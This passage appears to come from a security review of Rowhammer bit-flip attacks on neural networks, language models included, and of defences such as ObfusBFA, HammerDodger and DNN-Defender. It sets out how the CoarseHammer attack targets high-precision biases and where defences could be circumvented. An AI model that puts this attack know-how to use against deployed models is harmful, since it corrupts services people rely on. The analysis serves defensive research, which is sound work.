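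An attacker can choose which bits to flip without using gradients. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes a method that selects sign bits by the size of the weights alone, without running the model, but the attacker still needs the weights' values.

Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *HammerDodger* that ten chosen bit flips reduced a ResNet-20 to chance accuracy, while a larger number of random flips barely affected it.

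The attacker also needs exact locations, because Rowhammer can flip only certain weak memory cells, which stay in the same places. In tests of Blacksmith, a 2022 Rowhammer tool, on 40 memory modules, the median module flipped 33 of every million bits. A 4-kilobyte page of memory has 32,768 bits, so on that module a page contains about one weak cell. The attacker finds a page-sized slot of physical memory whose weak cell lines up with the target bit, then gets the operating system to place the model's page there. If the target has moved by even one byte, the flip changes a different weight, probably with little effect.

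Bit-flipping is a favourable case for obfuscation because the defender only has to make the attacker flip the wrong bits. A function-preserving transformation leaves the input gradients unchanged, but it changes where the important bits are.

### ObfusBFA's dummy operations

*ObfusBFA* (2025) describes a defence against bit-flip attacks that adds randomised dummy operations to the model. The defender first looks for critical bits, then inserts dummy layers and neurons to hide the location of those bits from the attacker. The defence also protects the program code that runs the model, which some attacks corrupt instead of the weights.

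For example, suppose a layer has 64 units with 100 one-byte weights each, stored one unit after another from the start of a page. The attacker wants the first weight of unit 40, at byte 3,901. If the defender inserts three dummy units near the start, the target moves to byte 4,201, which is on the next page. A flip at byte 3,901 now hits unit 37. The output stays the same as long as the dummies' outgoing weights are zero.

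*ObfusBFA* assumes an attacker who knows the original weights and how the defence works, but doesn't know the random draws and can't see the transformed model. It reports that the defence protects against both attacks that lower overall accuracy and attacks that force particular wrong answers, across several datasets and architectures.

The adaptive tests include an attacker with a larger flip budget, but flipping more bits is a crude way to use knowledge of the design. A better attacker could apply many random sets of dummies to their own copy and find the addresses where a flip does the most damage on average, as expectation over transformation does for images. In the example, if the number of dummies ahead of the target were equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, a flip at any of the four possible addresses would hit the target a quarter of the time. The real defence may vary the layout much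 more, but a larger budget alone doesn't test whether that variation would stop this attack.

An attacker who could read the transformed model from memory could repeat the search on the new layout instead of guessing, and long runs of zeros might even reveal the dummies. The defence therefore depends partly on how often the defender changes the layout. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that a service usually loads a model once and then answers many requests, so flipped bits corrupt every later answer in the session. If the layout changed only at loading, the attacker would have the whole session to find it.

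A dummy unit takes as much storage and arithmetic as a real one, so four of them would add about 6% to a 64-unit layer. *ObfusBFA* describes the defence as efficient and reports its running time and memory use, but does not report how much larger the stored weights become.

### Shuffling the channels every second

HammerDodger randomly permutes each layer's output channels in memory, and the next layer's inputs to match, without adding anything to the model. A channel is a convolutional layer's equivalent of a hidden unit. HammerDodger also loads the model in a shuffled order, so the original layout never appears in memory.

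Gongye and colleagues assume that the attacker can find the moved bits instantly, but the best technique they knew of still took dozens of seconds to move a page into place and flip a bit. They therefore suggest shuffling every second.

Shuffling doesn't repair a corrupted weight, which moves with its channel, and a random flip occasionally hits an important bit. HammerDodger therefore checks the model using 20 stored images, running one after each batch of normal inputs. If the outputs differ too much on average from their clean values, it reloads the model from disk.

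| | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shuffle | 2.44 ms | 4.71 ms | 14.36 ms |
| One check | 0.42 ms | 0.61 ms | 1.63 ms |
| One reload | 25.71 ms | 37.3 ms | 209.71 ms |
| Images per second, undefended | 2,370 | 1,641 | 86.3 |
| Images per second, defended, no reloads | 2,351 | 1,628 | 85.1 |

Gongye and colleagues prepared 20 damaging sets of bit flips for each network and tested the defence over 4,000 random shuffles. With a strict reload threshold, all three models kept their original accuracy or lost very little. Frequent reloads slowed the ImageNet model by less than 10% and the smaller models by more.

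These flips were apparently chosen for the original layout, so the experiments test the defence against a weaker attacker than the one in its threat model. The number of possible orders is again a poor measure of security. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to order 64 channels, but in a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, a given weight can end up in only 64 × 64 = 4,096 places. In ResNet-20's first layer, where the input order is fixed and there are 16 output channels, a weight has only 16 possible places.

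HammerDodger's order might also leak. *BlackJack* (2023) and *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) study a related defence, which shuffles the order of a network's multiplications to stop attackers from reading weights through side channels. Earlier software versions leaked their secret order through side channels, and an attack on the division step in the usual shuffling algorithm could recover it. BlackJack shuffles in hardware, which adds 0.56% to the running time, compared with over 100% in software. HammerDodger draws its orders in software, so it is worth checking for a similar leak.

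*DeepShuffle* (Luo, Rakin and colleagues, 2024) uses channel shuffling on FPGAs, reprogrammable chips that cloud customers may share. The attacker disturbs the power supply while weights are moving onto the chip, and learns by trial and error which moments do the most damage. This works without knowledge of the weights, but only if they arrive in the same order each time. Shuffling changes the order and adds about 3% to inference time. Luo, Rakin and colleagues report that the defence still gave enough protection when they tested it against an attacker who knows the shuffling principle.

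### Moving rows inside the memory chip

DNN-Defender relocates weights in the memory hardware, and the new location doesn't need to be secret. Copying a row restores the charge in its cells, so the attacker has to restart the hammering from zero, even if they know where the row went. In one kind of phone memory, a bit flips after about 4,800 activations, and a swap takes only 270 nanoseconds.

The defender can't keep moving everything, so they choose which rows to protect by repeatedly running the attacker's own bit search, each time skipping the bits already found. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues tested an attacker who knows this and looks for unprotected bits. On VGG-11, the attacker needed about six times as many extra flips when the number of protected bits rose from 2,000 to 8,000. With 24,000 protected, the attack did about as badly as random flips.

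A protected ResNet-20 also kept its full 91.71% accuracy after 1,150 attempted flips, though the defender had protected the same number of vulnerable bits. With Randomized Row-Swap, which moves the row being hammered but not the weights, accuracy fell to 75.65% after 342 flips. All these results come from simulations. The defence also requires memory-controller support, which a cloud customer can't add to an existing server.

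### An attack that accepts any bit

HammerDodger and ObfusBFA rely on random bit flips being nearly harmless. Abumandour and colleagues' attack, CoarseHammer, exploits an exception, the few small groups of numbers that quantised models keep at higher precision than the 8 bits or fewer used for most weights. In image classifiers these are the biases, which the model adds to every output of a channel and usually stores as 32-bit integers. In language models they are mainly the normalisation weights.

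Flipping bit k of an integer changes its value by 2ᵏ steps. Suppose a 32-bit bias has a scale of 0.0004 and the channel's outputs run from 0 to 6. Flipping bit 14 shifts the channel by 0.0004 × 16,384 ≈ 6.6, which is more than its range. Higher bits cause larger shifts, so flipping any one of the top 18 bits would shift the channel by more than its range.

The attacker therefore needs only the architecture and a way to place the right memory pages, not the weights, gradients or test data. On ResNet-18, one random flip among the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for a flip among the 8-bit weights. When every attempted flip succeeded, CoarseHammer reduced ten models, including four language models, to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs.

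An attacker who can use any of many bits is also much more likely to find one that flips. One gigabyte of memory gives the attacker 262,144 pages to choose from. If only one in every 100 million bits can flip, the chance of finding a page where the bit at one exact position can flip is 262,144 × 0.00000001, or about 0.26%. If any of 1,120 bits in the target page will do, the number in just 35 biases, the chance rises to about 95%. At this level of vulnerability, CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of simulated runs, while three earlier attacks never succeeded.

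On a real desktop computer, with 16 suitable pages, the median attack reduced all four language models to 25% accuracy on a four-choice test, the same as guessing. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 21.6%.

Abumandour and colleagues argue that HammerDodger and ObfusBFA wouldn't stop this attack, because it doesn't use the positions they change, but they didn't test it against either defence. The argument is strong for the shuffling itself, since the list still contains only biases after it is shuffled. But HammerDodger's check would probably detect the damage and reload the model, so the attacker would have to keep hammering and might cause frequent interruptions more than lasting damage.

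ObfusBFA might also do better than the argument suggests. CoarseHammer finds its target pages by loading a dummy model of the same architecture and observing the order of the software's memory requests. Extra layers and neurons would change that order, unless the attacker could work out the transformed architecture. Some flips would also hit dummy units and do no harm. No independent test of ObfusBFA seems to have been published.

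The assumption about random flips isn't always safe even without this attack. After up to 64 flips spread evenly over all the parameters, five of the six image and speech classifiers usually kept their accuracy. The sixth, a small speech model with 9.7% of its bits in high-precision numbers, fell to chance accuracy in 33.4% of runs.

Moving the weights should still hinder attacks that need exact bits. *Invisible Hands* (2025) presents an attack on language models that doesn't require the protected model's weights, gradients or data. As Abumandour and colleagues describe it, the attacker ranks the weights of a public model with the same architecture to choose which bits to flip, then flips the same bits in the protected model. If those bits have moved, the ranking no longer gives their positions.

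The high-precision numbers need a different kind of protection, but they make up less than 0.04% of the parameter bits in the four language models. A defender could store three copies of them and take a majority vote, using less than 0.1% more space. Many existing defences cover only the main weights. The error-correcting codes that Duan and colleagues combine with permutation would help only if they covered the high-precision numbers too.
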